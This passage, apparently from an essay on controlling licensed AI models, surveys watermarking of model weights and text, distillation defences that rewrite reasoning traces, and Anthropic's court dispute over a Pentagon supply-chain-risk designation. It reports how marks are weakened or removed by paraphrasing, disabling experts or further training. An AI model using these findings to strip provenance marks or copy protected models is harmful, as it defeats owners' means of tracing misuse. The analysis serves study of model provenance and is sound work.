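WoE's detection rate fell mostly in the first 500 steps and then levelled off. Disabling every expert that might carry the mark removed it, but lowered the model's accuracy on standard tests by 5 to 6 points. Rewriting the text was easier. After another language model paraphrased the marked texts, WoE detected 34.9% of those from OLMoE and 57.0% of those from DeepSeek.

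*OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) marks a model's text by changing only the model's last layer, which turns its internal state into a probability for each possible next token. The change favours similar words in passages with similar meanings, so the mark is more likely to survive a paraphrase. It survived in 90.7% of paraphrased texts from one model and 79.1% from another. The owner detects the mark by comparing how likely the text is under the marked and unmarked versions of the model.

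Bakshi and colleagues also trained a marked Llama model to follow instructions, as many users do. Detection stayed at 100% on news-style text but fell to 69.9% on answers to instructions, which is what people would use the new model to write. KGW-D's rate on those answers was 9.0%. When they tried to erase the marks by training on web text, all the marks they tested faded, though OpenStamp's lasted longest.

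Both methods need the unmarked weights to stay private, because anyone who has both versions can compare them. Neither therefore works for models already in circulation. A false alarm rate of 1% is also far above the one in a million that LoRA-Key and AuthenLoRA aim for, so an owner would have to pool many texts from the same source before accusing anyone.

If everyone who uses a publicly released model downloads the same file, the mark identifies the model but not the user. Because most uses of the model are allowed, finding the mark also doesn't show that someone broke the restrictions. Gated access would let the developer give each approved user a different mark, as an actor can with her licensees.

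### Defences against distillation

With language models, extraction is usually called distillation. Many developers forbid it in their terms, apparently with little effect. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) describes a technical defence for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. A second language model rewrites the reasoning so that it still makes sense and leads to the right answer but is poor training material. This cut the accuracy of copies by up to 61.3% without making the original less accurate. The same approach can plant a mark in the copy that the owner can later detect with almost no false alarms.

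This method works because customers mainly want the answer, so the provider can degrade the reasoning. A portrait or recording has no comparable part that the provider could degrade without making it less useful to the customer. The method also requires a hosted service, since anyone with the weights can generate the original reasoning.

A mark in the weights works better against copying. Te Lintelo and colleagues trained an ordinary model on text from models marked with WoE, and detected the mark in about 80% of the texts the newly trained model produced. A developer could therefore sometimes recognise a copy of an open-weight model, even if the licence could not prevent the copying.

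### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Some customers reject use limits altogether. Anthropic, which keeps the weights of its Claude models private, asked the US government for assurances that nobody would use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September 2026.

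The appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August a federal court in California had ruled for Anthropic on a parallel designation under a different law, finding it unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case it had lost, but as of mid-November the appeals ruling stood.

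A military customer has unusual reasons to worry about a supplier's influence, and courts often defer to governments on national security. But a film studio could also object to a supplier's influence, on a smaller scale. If an actor's agent can update the filter on her voice model, suspend it during a strike and refuse permits after 24 months, the agent can also stop the model halfway through a production, by mistake or to gain leverage in a dispute over money.

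A studio with that worry will prefer to have the weights, which would leave the actor with little to rely on beyond the contract. She may be able to keep the controls if she limits her own power over them. The contract could list the only grounds for suspension, require notice before any change to the filter, and have an independent company run the permit server. The studio would then depend on that company rather than on someone it might be in a dispute with.
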